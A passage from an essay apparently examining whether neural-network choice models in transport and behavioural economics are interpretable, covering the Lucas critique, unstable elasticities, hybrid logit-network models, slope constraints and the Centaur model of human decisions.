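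In the earlier example of three commuters, a constant model that gives everyone a 0.50 probability of driving matches the overall share of drivers exactly, and a person can run it without arithmetic. But it predicts that a £1 charge on driving would have no effect, when all three commuters would become less likely to drive.

### What counts as realistic

Choice modellers have often revised their models because the predictions were unrealistic. The logit model is a standard example. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the operator then paints half the buses blue. The logit formula treats the blue bus as a new option with the same utility as the red one, so it gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The predicted share of drivers falls from 50 to 33 per cent, even though only the colour of some buses has changed. Hsieh, Ke and colleagues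 (2025), in *Logit neural-network utility*, mention a well-known solution, the nested logit model, which groups similar options.

Other researchers changed the assumptions about how people think. The best-known example is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) summarise the theory in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, overestimate the chance of rare events and may judge outcomes against a reference point.

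Wang, Mo and Zhao mostly judge realism by a model's responses. For example, the utility of a bus ride should fall as its price rises, and a fare cut of ten cents should not make large numbers of drivers switch to the bus. Interpretation loss also depends only on responses. A network could do well on all these tests without making decisions the way people do. The second step of their argument can therefore mean either that a model needs realistic responses or that it needs realistic reasoning, and the two readings face different objections.

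### When a new policy changes the true function

Planners have a particular reason to want more than a good fit to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to how well it evaluates policies. People act partly on their expectations, which a new policy can change, so a relationship measured under the old policy may no longer hold.

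One of Lucas's examples was inflation. In a simplified version, firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than people expected:

output above trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose a is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. A year of 4 per cent inflation then raises output by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 per cent. An analyst who studied many such years would find what looked like a stable trade-off, and might advise the government to keep inflation at 4 per cent. But once people expected 4 per cent, the gain would be 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0.

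Lucas expressed the general problem with an equation for the state of the economy, y, in the next period:

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t).

Here x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks and θ for the numbers that describe people's behaviour. Standard practice treated θ as fixed, but Lucas made it depend on λ, the rule that policymakers follow. For example, if a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households that know it will soon end have little reason to cut their spending, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

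Something similar could happen with fares. Suppose a bus operator has only ever cut fares for a week at a time, and each time some car drivers try the bus and then go back to driving. If the operator announced a permanent cut, some of them might switch for good, but the operator couldn't tell from past data how many.

Lucas's argument supports the second step, because it shows why a planner needs more than a model that fits the data. It also raises a problem for the definition Wang, Mo and Zhao adopt. Lucas argued that a policy change can alter the true relationship itself. A network could therefore match s\* exactly under today's fares and still be wrong after the fares change, because s\* would have changed too. A model of how commuters form expectations might still work. But if the data come only from the old policy, interpretation loss can't distinguish that model from a curve that merely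 fits.

Building a model from a theory of individual decisions doesn't guarantee that it will still hold after a policy change either. Many modern macroeconomic models have "deep" parameters that are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. Samuel Hurtado of the Bank of Spain notes in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* that earlier research had already found that these parameters shifted after policy changes because the models were misspecified. Most of the parameters also drifted in Hurtado's own results.

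Lucas thought economists could still make useful forecasts by estimating how behaviour depends on the policy rule. This would work only for rules that the public knew and understood, so policymakers who wanted to forecast how citizens would respond had to take them "into their confidence".

### Unrealistic assumptions that predict well

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and only need to be good enough approximations for the purpose at hand. In his view, the only way to tell whether they are is to check the theory's predictions. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player calculates every angle from complicated formulas. Nobody believes that players do this, but they would not be experts if they couldn't get much the same result some other way.

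Friedman went further and argued that important theories must be unrealistic, because they explain a lot with a little. On this view, a logit model with two weights is no worse for leaving out most of what a commuter thinks about. This supports a preference for simple models, and it counts against the second step if "realistic" refers to reasoning.

Friedman's standard does not help the constant model, which makes false predictions as soon as fares change. Friedman also insisted that a theory include an account of where it works. The textbook formula for falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather. A logit model fitted to small fare changes may likewise fail if a city abolishes fares. By Friedman's standard, the model's success with small changes is relevant evidence, but the planner also needs to know whether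 it works for large ones.

If "realistic" refers only to responses, Friedman hardly disagrees with Wang, Mo and Zhao. A researcher who judges a network by its distance from s\* is judging its predictions, as Friedman recommended, and can ignore whether people make decisions the way the network does.

### Prediction and information

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. Analysts may want to predict the responses or to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians began by assuming a model for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression. The rest treated the inside as unknown and looked for any algorithm, such as a neural network, that predicted the responses well.

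Breiman complained that the majority of statisticians drew conclusions about the model's mechanism, not nature's. In one example, a researcher studied whether a university paid women less than men by fitting a linear regression to staff salaries, using gender and 25 other variables that described academic performance. The weight on gender was statistically significant, which people accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysis had focused on the model and not on the problem. Standard checks might not have helped much, because when Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear.

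This gives Wang, Mo and Zhao some support, because a readable weight may persuade people even if the model describes the world poorly. Breiman's remedy was to give nature and the model the same case and see how close their outputs are. Wang, Mo and Zhao use nearly the same test for interpretability, but Breiman called it predictive accuracy.

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, write that machine learning "solves a different problem" from the one economists usually work on. Wang, Mo and Zhao describe the difference as predicting ŷ versus estimating β̂. In a commuting study, ŷ would be the forecast of whether someone drives, and β̂ the estimated weight on the cost of driving. They associate neural networks with predicting ŷ, and both choice models and interpretation with estimating β̂. Yet interpretation loss involves no weights, so it belongs on the prediction side. Elasticities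 are harder to place, since an analyst can calculate them from predicted probabilities but uses them to describe how people respond.

Judea Pearl (2020), a computer scientist known for work on causation, makes a different distinction in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*. When Breiman's paper first came out, Pearl read it as separating models that describe data from causal models, which describe the process that generates the data. If an operator charges higher fares on its busiest routes, for example, a model that describes the data accurately may show more passengers where fares are higher. The operator would be wrong to conclude that raising fares attracts passengers.

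### What the constant model proves

The third step of the argument assumes that simulatability has no upper limit. But Wang, Mo and Zhao also write that the simplest choice models are "fully interpretable" by this standard, in which case a constant model can be as interpretable as they are, but not more so. Lipton's limit of "reasonable" time fits this reading, since a two-weight logit and a constant model both fall well within it.

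Even if simulatability has no upper limit, the constant model shows only that a simulatable model can be useless, not that "interpretable" must mean something else. A definition of interpretability can be correct even if some models that meet it are useless. Lipton presented interpretability as something people want in addition to good predictive scores, and the constant model's scores are already poor.

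A defender of simulatability can therefore ask for the most accurate model among those a person can work through. In symbols, the task is to

minimise L(s) over all s in F_k,

where L is the interpretation loss and F_k is the set of models that the intended user can run in k minutes. The constant model is in this set but will rarely win. In the earlier cycling example, the best constant does no better or worse than a logit with a single weight on distance, and both have a loss of 0.08. A rule that asks whether the trip is of medium length, and answers 0.80 if so and 0.20 if not, has a loss of zero and takes a few seconds to apply.

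The best simulatable model may still be far from the truth when behaviour is complicated, and it may be hard to find. Reichman and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a checklist for choosing a car. A buyer lists the features that matter, such as an electric motor or a low price, and accepts any car that has at least a certain number of them. In the model, each feature has a weight of 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Finding a checklist that fits a set of recorded choices is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the weights can be any real numbers, standard methods can find a good fit efficiently, but the result may no longer be a readable checklist.

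This applies to the hardest cases. A short list of candidate features causes no difficulty, because 20 features allow only about a million possible checklists, which a computer can search quickly. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten features from 1,000, even though a person could easily use the resulting checklist. The defender's proposal is coherent, but researchers may sometimes have to settle for a readable model that is not the most accurate one available.

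Wang, Mo and Zhao are still right that if journals or managers reward simplicity alone, modellers have a reason to leave out real features of behaviour. Requiring modellers to report accuracy as well would deal with this problem without changing the meaning of "interpretability".

### A perfect copy that nobody understands

Wang, Mo and Zhao's definition has an awkward consequence at the opposite extreme. Suppose a computer simulation reproduced every commuter's decisions exactly, including the activity of each brain cell. It would match the true behavioural mechanism and have an interpretation loss of zero, so by their definition it would be perfectly interpretable. Yet scientists could run it for years without understanding why commuters choose the bus. In a sense, scientists already have such a model in the commuters themselves, who match their own behaviour perfectly.

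Hsieh and colleagues describe a less extreme version of the problem. A network may approximate the true model of a person's decisions closely enough to predict them well, but lose the insights the true model would have given. They also warn that if only a rather complex network can explain the data, its interpretation may be too complex to be interesting.

The perfect copy is a stronger objection to defining interpretability as truth to the mechanism than the constant model is to defining it as simulatability. It is odd to call the copy interpretable when nobody understands it, whereas anyone who sees the constant model understands it completely, although there is little to understand.

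Wang, Mo and Zhao could reply that scientists can query the copy, just as a planner could query the sealed machine in the earlier example. Scientists could simulate the same commuter on the same morning at two fares, and any difference in the probability of taking the bus would be due to the fare. For a commuter described by 25 inputs, they could estimate every elasticity with 26 runs, one with the original inputs and one with each input slightly changed. They could also run the whole simulated population at a new fare to forecast its effect. These estimates and forecasts might be all a planner needs.

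The reply is weaker for more general questions. Testing every combination of just five values for each of the 25 inputs would take about 3 × 10^17 runs. Scientists would have to guess which patterns mattered and condense them into an account short enough for a person to follow. They could check that account against the copy, but they would understand the account, not the copy itself.

Psychologists already use networks in roughly this way. Reichman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Peterson and others that compared an unrestricted network with networks constrained to follow particular theories of decision-making. A modified prospect theory, in which the effects of losses and small probabilities depend on the context, predicted people's choices as well as the unrestricted network did. The unrestricted network's accuracy gave the researchers a target to match with a theory they could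 understand.

### What the model is for

Friedman noted that a theory can work for one purpose and fail for another. For example, a theory that predicts which pricing system an industry will adopt may not predict whether prosecutors will find enough evidence to take a conspiracy case to court. Similarly, which meaning of interpretability to choose depends on what the model is for.

Suppose a bus operator sells 100,000 tickets a day at £2 and is considering a fare of £2.50. If the elasticity is −0.4, the 25 per cent increase will reduce ticket sales by about 10 per cent, and daily revenue will rise from £200,000 to £225,000. If the elasticity is −1.2, sales will fall by about 30 per cent and revenue will fall to £175,000. The operator needs the right elasticity even if nobody can follow the calculation, so closeness to real behaviour matters more than simulatability here. The model should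 also have been tested on lasting fare increases of a similar size, for the reason Lucas gave. Simulatability would still help somewhat, because an analyst who can read the model may notice that it treats unfamiliar fares absurdly.

An audit of a single decision favours simulatability, because a rejected job applicant, like the defence lawyer, needs a model simple enough to check. Closeness to the process that generated the data may even be a fault. Suppose a company trains a model on its managers' past hiring decisions, and the managers discriminated against women. A model that matched their choices perfectly would have an interpretation loss of zero and discriminate just as they did. Lipton raises a similar concern about models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. People may trust such a model to predict accurately, but not to account for racial bias in its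 training data or for its own part in the over-policing of some neighbourhoods.

Someone who wants a psychological theory needs a model that is both true and understandable. The formulas that predict a billiard player's shots would not satisfy a psychologist who wants to know how players aim. Reichman and colleagues say that scientists want both to predict which option people will choose and to explain why they prefer it. Prospect theory attempts both, using formulas to predict choices between lotteries and giving reasons that can be stated in a sentence. A low interpretation loss would not establish that those reasons are the real ones, because people who reason differently can have the same choice probabilities.

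## Do accurate networks give believable elasticities?

A network can estimate choice probabilities almost perfectly and still give badly wrong elasticities, because an elasticity depends on the slope of the probability curve. Suppose a fitted curve differs from the true one by a small, rapid wobble:

s(x) = s\*(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The curves are never more than 0.01 apart, so the squared error is at most 0.0001. But the slope of the wobble is 10 cos(1000x), so the slope of the fitted curve can be wrong by as much as 10.

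If x were a fare in pounds, that wobble would repeat more than once per penny and nobody would notice it. A slower wobble is a bigger problem. In the earlier logit example of a £5 drive, the probability of driving was 0.73, its slope was −0.039 per pound and the elasticity was −0.27. Adding 0.01 sin(10x) changes the probability by at most one percentage point, but it can change the slope by 0.1 in either direction. Depending on where the peaks fall, the elasticity could be anywhere from −0.95 to +0.42. The value of time, which should be £12 an hour, could be £3.40 or −£8, and it would be infinite wherever the curve was flat.

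Held-out data would rarely reveal the fault. An analyst would need about 63,000 held-out choices to distinguish this curve from the true one by squared error, using the same threshold as for the three commuters earlier.

A logit model can't wobble like this, because its slope is the cost weight times P(1 − P). If its probabilities are right over a range of costs, its slope must be about right too. Networks have no such link between probabilities and slope. Wang, Wang and Zhao note that it is possible to prove that a network's estimated probabilities converge on the true ones, but much harder to prove the same for their slopes, since the estimated function may not have a slope at every point.

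The gap matters less for large changes. If every probability is within 0.01 of the truth, the predicted effect of a £1 charge is within 0.02 of the true effect, however much the curve wobbles between the two costs. The gap also matters less for smooth curves. Suppose the error never exceeds ε, and its second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, never exceeds M. Over a long enough range of costs, the error in the slope then can't exceed 2√(εM). A planner therefore has more reason to trust a network's elasticities if the network was constrained to be smooth.

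### One hundred networks from one survey

Wang, Wang and Zhao showed how unstable the slopes can be in practice. They used 8,418 answers from a 2017 survey in Singapore, in which people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and a self-driving car for hypothetical trips with different costs and times. They tried 100 randomly selected network designs, kept the most accurate one and trained it 100 times from different starting weights. On average, these networks predicted 5 to 8 percentage points more choices correctly than a logit model.

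Three of the networks had nearly the same accuracy (60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 per cent) but very different curves. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability began to climb steeply once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few answers.

The sudden fall implies a large error. If the true fall over those two dollars was, say, 20 percentage points, the network's probability must be wrong by at least 34 points at one end. Each curve describes a traveller who is average in every other respect, and few people in the survey may have resembled that traveller. This may explain how the network could make such a large error and still be accurate overall.

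The elasticities varied just as much. Across the 100 networks, the elasticity of public transport use with respect to its fare averaged −4.3, with a standard deviation of 9.6. The elasticity of driving with respect to its cost averaged −1.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0. If the driving elasticities followed a bell curve, more than a third of the networks would have predicted more driving when driving became more expensive. All the networks had the same design and training data, so the spread came entirely from the training process.

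Wang, Wang and Zhao conclude that averages over many networks or many people are more reliable than individual results. The average curve for driving fell most between about $5 and $20, which seems sensible. But once driving cost more than $20, the average predicted probability of using public transport fell as driving became more expensive, which is implausible because the two are substitutes. Averaging 100 networks cuts the random part of the error to about a tenth, but doesn't reduce errors that all the networks share.

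An average over the population also doesn't help a planner who needs to know how one group would respond. Han and colleagues object to relying on averages because policy decisions often concern a particular part of the market.

The median value of time looks more believable, at about $27 an hour in one of the networks. Wang, Wang and Zhao compare this with a review that found values between 21 and 254 per cent of the hourly wage, or roughly $6 to $70 at the average American wage. That range makes for a lenient test, and it relies on American wages although the survey was of people in Singapore. The same network also gave a sizeable share of people a negative value of time, which implies that they would pay to travel for longer.

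### Theory and network in one utility

Wang, Mo and Zhao tried to steady the network by tying it to a theory. Their hybrid model calculates the utility of each option as

v = (1 − d) × v_theory + d × v_network,

where d is a number between 0 and 1. With d at 0 the model is the theory alone, and with d at 1 it is the network alone. They fitted the theory first, froze it and then trained the network to improve on it. If both parts trained together, they reasoned, the network might absorb what the theory could have explained.

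They tested the idea on three kinds of choice. The travel data came from the same Singapore survey, with a logit model as the theory. The other two data sets came from earlier interviews about money. In one, people chose between risky payments, and the theory was prospect theory. In the other, people chose between payments at different times, and the theory was hyperbolic discounting, which allows for people being especially impatient for money they could have now.

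The table gives a three-layer network's results on held-out choices. Log loss is the average of −ln P for the options people chose, so lower is better. The last column gives the log loss of a model that assigns every option the same probability.

| | Theory | Network | Best hybrid | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: correct | 50.6% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 20% |
| Travel: log loss | 1.254 | 2.861 | 1.237 | 1.609 |
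| Risk: correct | 69.2% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Risk: log loss | 0.602 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.693 |
| Delay: correct | 56.7% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 50% |
| Delay: log loss | 0.684 | 0.909 | 0.437 | 0.693 |

The hybrid predicted the most choices correctly in all three cases. However, Wang, Mo and Zhao compared 26 values of d on the test set, which makes the best value look more accurate than it is. They advise anyone applying the method to choose d on separate data. With 1,648 travel choices in the test set, an accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, as large as the hybrid's lead over the network. The 6.4-point lead for delayed payments is too large to dismiss in this way.

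The network's curves were often unreasonable. The utility of taking the bus at first rose with the fare. In the delay data, the network gave some payments a higher utility if people had to wait longer for them. The elasticities for travel were much larger than the logit's:

| Effect of a one per cent increase | Logit | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus fare, on bus use | −0.58% | −1.84% | −0.94% |
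| Walking time, on walking | −1.78% | −6.30% | −2.48% |
| Bus fare, on walking | +0.15% | −0.56% | −0.26% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the network and the hybrid both predict less walking when buses become more expensive, even though some passengers should switch to walking. Of the 36 elasticities that link one option's cost or time to the use of another, nine are negative in the network and seven in the hybrid. The hybrid therefore did much more to shrink the network's elasticities than to correct their signs. The logit gets every sign right, but only because it assumes that all the other options gain the same percentage when one gets worse.

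It is hard to say which bus elasticity a planner should believe. The logit gives −0.58 and the single network −1.84. The average over 100 networks trained on the same survey was −4.3, but that figure is for public transport as a whole. These elasticities imply that a 10 per cent fare increase would reduce demand by roughly 6, 18 and 43 per cent respectively.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers combined individual elasticities. Wang, Mo and Zhao describe their figures as the response of market shares, but their formula adds up personal elasticities without weighting them by how likely each person is to take the bus. Suppose one person takes it with probability 0.01 and has an elasticity of −5, and another takes it with probability 0.9 and has an elasticity of −0.2. The simple average is −2.6, but total bus use has an elasticity of only −0.25, because the first person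 rarely takes the bus. A network that gives many people probabilities close to zero can therefore produce large average elasticities.

Steep slopes also make a model fragile. The researchers shifted each person's inputs slightly in the direction that would most damage the prediction. The network was more accurate than the logit on the original data, but clearly less accurate once the shifts exceeded 0.03 on the scale they used. Random noise of similar size did not change any model's accuracy much.

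Wang, Mo and Zhao also use the best value of d to judge how complete a theory is. The best value was 0.008 for travel, 0.05 for delay and 0.9 for risk, so they infer that prospect theory leaves the most unexplained. But d isn't the network's share of the utility, because the network can offset a small d by producing larger numbers. Even with d at 0.00001, the network raised accuracy on the risky choices from 69.2 to 75.6 per cent. The gap in accuracy between a theory and a free network supports the same ranking more directly.

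### Right more often, but further from the truth

In two of the three data sets, the network had a higher log loss than the theory it beat on accuracy. It did worse than a model that gave every option an equal chance. To see why this matters for interpretability, split the expected log loss into two parts:

E[−ln P] = E[Σ_k s\*_k ln(1/s\*_k)] + E[Σ_k s\*_k ln(s\*_k/s_k)].

As in the identity for squared error, the first part is noise that is the same for every model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they are equal. The difference in log loss between two models therefore estimates how much further one is from the true probabilities than the other.

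For travel, the network was far too certain, like the overconfident model in the commuting example. It was wrong about 44 per cent of choices. If it was nearly certain whenever it was right, its loss on the wrong predictions averaged about 6.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.15 per cent for the option the person took.

By Wang, Mo and Zhao's definition of interpretability, the evidence suggests that the network was less interpretable than the logit for travel and less interpretable than hyperbolic discounting for delay. The network was closer to the truth only for risk. Wang, Mo and Zhao report that the network had a worse log loss in two cases, but they treat this as an inconsistency between measures of prediction rather than as evidence about interpretability.

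The interpretation loss that Wang, Wang and colleagues defined uses squared differences. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, so the two could rank models differently. Computing squared errors on the same test choices would show whether they do. For travel, the squared errors would probably agree with the log loss, since a model that is nearly certain and often wrong does badly on both.

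The hybrid's advantage also depends on the number of layers. With three layers, its log loss for travel was only 0.017 better than the logit's. With five layers and the same d, a hybrid still predicted 56.4 per cent of choices correctly, but its log loss was 3.118, far worse than the logit's. By the paper's definition, that hybrid would be worse than the logit.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Dividing all of a network's utilities by the same number makes its probabilities less extreme without changing which option is most likely. That would lower an overconfident network's log loss and reduce its oversized elasticities. But it wouldn't change the shape of the utility curve, so the bus would still become more attractive as its fare rose.

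### Accepted theory as a substitute for truth

In a real survey nobody knows the true probabilities, so Wang, Mo and Zhao judge the three models mostly by looking at their curves. They add a second condition to their definition, that a model should be consistent with "accepted behavior knowledge". A model can meet this condition and still be far from the truth, as it can with Han and colleagues' credibility test.

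They also apply the new condition unevenly. They call the hybrid more interpretable than the network because its curves are more regular, and more interpretable than the logit because its curves are more detailed. The extra detail might be real behaviour or noise, and a graph can't show which. A hybrid that contains a logit will also tend to agree with the logit, so some of the agreement comes from the model's design and is not evidence about commuters.

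Judging a model by theory is still reasonable when the data cannot answer the question. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) separates three questions a planner might ask: what people do at prices already in the data, what they would do at prices outside that range, and what they would do if someone changed the price. Aboutaleb and colleagues argue that data alone can answer only the first. Prices outside the observed range have no effect on the training loss, so without further assumptions the curve there is arbitrary. The network whose driving curve turned upwards above $25 is an example. An analyst who rejects that part of the curve because people dislike paying more is overruling hardly any data.

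The case is also strong for the bus fares in Singapore, because the researchers set the fares in the hypothetical trips by experimental design, so that high fares did not coincide with better routes or busier times. If utility appears to rise with the fare in such data, the network has most likely fitted noise.

With records of real purchases, a wrong sign may instead reflect how sellers set prices, as with the higher fares on busy routes described earlier. Aboutaleb and colleagues borrow a similar example about hotels, which charge more in peak season, when they are also fullest. The wrong sign is useful here because it lets the analyst notice that the model has left out the season. Forcing the slope to be negative would hide that omission without correcting it.

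The same habit can stop researchers from discovering anything new. Prospect theory began with choices that expected utility, the accepted theory of the time, could not explain. A reviewer who required every model to agree with expected utility would have called prospect theory uninterpretable. Its curves are not especially regular. It implies an almost infinite slope near a zero chance of winning, because people greatly exaggerate tiny chances. In the tests with shifted inputs, prospect theory's accuracy also fell faster than the network's.

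Elasticities for walking are harder to judge. *DeepLogit* (2025) applies several networks to route choice, and four of them gave positive elasticities for walks of less than 15 minutes, meaning they predicted that a slightly longer walk would make a route more popular. Standard theory assumes that a longer walk makes a route less attractive. The networks may have fitted noise, routes with longer walks may have had advantages that the data did not record, or some people may like a short walk. Agreement among the four networks doesn't show which explanation is right, since all of them could have learned the same misleading pattern. Rejecting the result as irregular would rule out the third explanation without testing it.

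Theory gives little guidance on some parts of a choice model. Aboutaleb and colleagues point out that modellers can usually say which sign a cost weight should have, but often guess wrongly about which options people treat as similar. Where theory gives little guidance, they prefer to let an algorithm choose between models by performance on held-out data.

### Constraining the slope

If theory is going to decide what counts as a believable slope, researchers can build it into the training instead of checking the curves afterwards. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Shenhao Wang, did this in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: Enhancing Behavioral Regularity with Gradient Regularization*. They first measured a model's "regularity", which is the share of people whose probability of choosing an option falls when its cost rises. They then trained networks to minimise

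L + λ Σ_n R_n,

where L is the log loss and R_n adds up any slopes for person n that have the wrong sign. The number λ sets how heavily the training penalises them.

On 10,000 trips from a Chicago travel survey, an ordinary network had a lower log loss on test trips than the logit (0.676 against 0.713). In Singapore, by contrast, the network did far worse. One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues stopped training when performance on separate validation data stopped improving, whereas Wang, Mo and Zhao trained for a fixed 5,000 rounds. Networks are therefore not bound to be overconfident.

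Yet the Chicago network's regularity was only 0.888, compared with 0.998 for the logit. In these real data, the network was apparently closer to the true probabilities than the logit, but it got some of their slopes wrong. For about one person in nine, it failed to predict that a higher cost would clearly reduce demand. With the penalty, regularity rose to 0.990 and the log loss fell slightly, to 0.672, so correcting the slopes did not make the predictions worse.

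The penalty helped most when data were scarce. With samples of only 1,000 trips, it raised regularity by about 20 percentage points and improved the fit. When networks trained on trips with lower driving costs were tested on the most expensive fifth of trips, the penalty raised the regularity of the worst networks by about 65 points. This supports the view of Aboutaleb and colleagues that theory is most useful beyond the range of the data.

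A penalty also allows for people who contradict the theory, because the network can accept a wrong-signed slope if the data support it strongly enough. If a heavier penalty (a larger λ) improves predictions for new people, the theory's assumption is probably helping, and if it makes them worse, the assumption may be false. This reading seems more natural than Feng and colleagues' suggestion that people may not behave as the theory assumes if a network needs a large λ to predict well.

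Stricter constraints can produce models that satisfy the rule without being informative. *TasteNet-MNL*, Han and colleagues' model in which a network sets each person's weights, can force every cost weight to be negative or zero. Feng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the Chicago data. The first replaced any positive weight with zero. No one in that model responded to a higher cost by travelling more, but on average only 43 per cent clearly travelled less, and cost had almost no effect on the rest. The second used an exponential to keep every weight below zero and gave a regularity of 0.999.

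Modellers can also constrain how smooth the curves are. Salvadé and Hillel build each utility from pieces of curve, fitted to the data with many small decision trees instead of a neural network. The modeller decides whether a utility must always fall with cost and how smoothly the pieces must join. The crudest version is a staircase, which can predict well but gives an elasticity that is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. Across nine kinds of choice model, versions with learned curves had a lower log loss than the linear version in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the smoother curves overfitted less. Smoothness also limits the error in a slope, so here the same constraint improves both predictions and elasticities.

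### The right sign but what size?

More powerful predictors can still give implausible elasticities. In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, large networks that can make predictions for a new table of data without retraining. These models were 3 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a logit. But in a survey about wearable devices, one of them, TabPFN, predicted lower demand at a higher price in only 41 per cent of cases. When the price of one device rose by 10 per cent, TabPFN predicted that its market share would rise by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit predicted a fall of 4.8 points.

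Wang, Sun and colleagues propose an adapter that uses the foundation model's predictions to correct a logit. They fit the logit's weights first and freeze them, then train a small network to turn the predictions into a correction to each utility. When an analyst changes a price, the correction stays fixed, so only the logit responds. They prove that the value of time then equals the logit's exactly. If they trained both parts together, the correction could take over the effect of cost, much as happened in the hybrid with shared inputs that Sifringer and colleagues tested.

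The table compares the adapter with other models on a Swiss survey and on trips in London. In all these models, demand always falls when the price rises.

| Model | Correct, Swiss survey | Value of time (francs an hour) | Correct, London | Value of time, public transport (pounds an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 63.6% | 91.6 | 70.8% | 19.8 |
| Network with only the sign fixed | 63.1% | No single value | 52.6% | No single value |
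| *TasteNet-MNL* | 70.2% | 73.8 | 72.4% | 8.3 |
| Adapter | 76.2% | 91.6 | 72.9% | 19.8 |

Both values of time for London have the expected sign, but one is more than twice the other, so a planner's estimate of what the hours saved by a new rail line are worth would differ by the same factor. The adapter's greater accuracy is no reason to prefer its value of time, because that value would be the same even if the foundation model's predictions were useless. Wang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if the logit has the wrong form, the correction cannot fix the trade-off between time and money.

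Some of the accuracy also depends on whether the test data includes people from the training data. An earlier version, *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026), reported gains of up to 13 percentage points over the logit. The later paper found a similar gain on the Swiss survey when answers from the same people appeared in both the training and test data, but a gain of 5.7 to 6.8 points for people who were not in the training data.

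If the correction is kept fixed, someone who already faces a fare of 22 francs and an otherwise identical person whose fare has just risen from 20 to 22 may also get different predictions, because the foundation model received the 22-franc fare only in the first case. When Wang, Sun and colleagues gave it the new price in the Swiss survey, the predicted response became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, and the values of time moved away from the logit's. They have no validated rule for choosing between the two versions. The survey might provide one, since each respondent answered nine questions with different prices and times. Researchers could check which version better predicts how the same person's choices change between questions.

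## Does predicting choices reveal how people make them?

A choice probability function gives the chance of each choice in each situation. Cognitive scientists usually use "mechanism" to mean the steps a person takes to get from the options to a decision. Two people can follow different steps and still make the same choices.

Suppose four experts have each rated two products good or bad, and a shopper trusts the first expert most and the fourth least. The shopper could give each product 0.9 points for a good rating from the first expert, 0.8 from the second, 0.7 from the third and 0.6 from the fourth, then pick the product with the higher total. Or the shopper could follow a rule that psychologists call take-the-best, looking at the first expert's ratings, picking the better-rated product if they differ, and moving on to the next expert only if they don't.

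| Ratings of product A | Ratings of product B | Choice by weighing everything | Choice by take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | A (1.7 against 1.5) | A |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | A (1.4 against 0.7) | A |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | B (1.5 against 0.9) | A |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | B (1.3 against 0.8) | A |

Of the 120 possible pairs of products with different ratings, the two rules pick the same product in 110 and different products in nine. In the remaining pair, the weighted scores tie. A researcher who showed shoppers only the 110 pairs where the rules agree could record a million choices without learning which rule the shoppers followed.

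The other nine pairs would quickly separate these two rules, but they would not separate some others. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) represents take-the-best as a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first difference always decides the result. Leaving aside random errors, a shopper who used this weighted sum would make the same choice in all 120 pairs as a shopper who stopped at the first difference. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to observe something besides their choices, such as which ratings they looked at.

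### One model for 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, covers choices between risky options but not how people learn or plan. Binz and colleagues wanted one model for any experiment that researchers can describe in words, as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

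The researchers gathered data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The tasks included memory tests, planning games and "bandit" games, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers turned each session into text that gave the instructions, what the person saw and how the person responded. They then took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights, and kept those weights fixed while training new weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total, to predict the human responses.

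For the main test, Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and then predicted the choices of the remaining 10 per cent. The test compared it with Llama before the extra training and with 14 specialised models, mostly from cognitive science. Other tests used tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
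|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A planning game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

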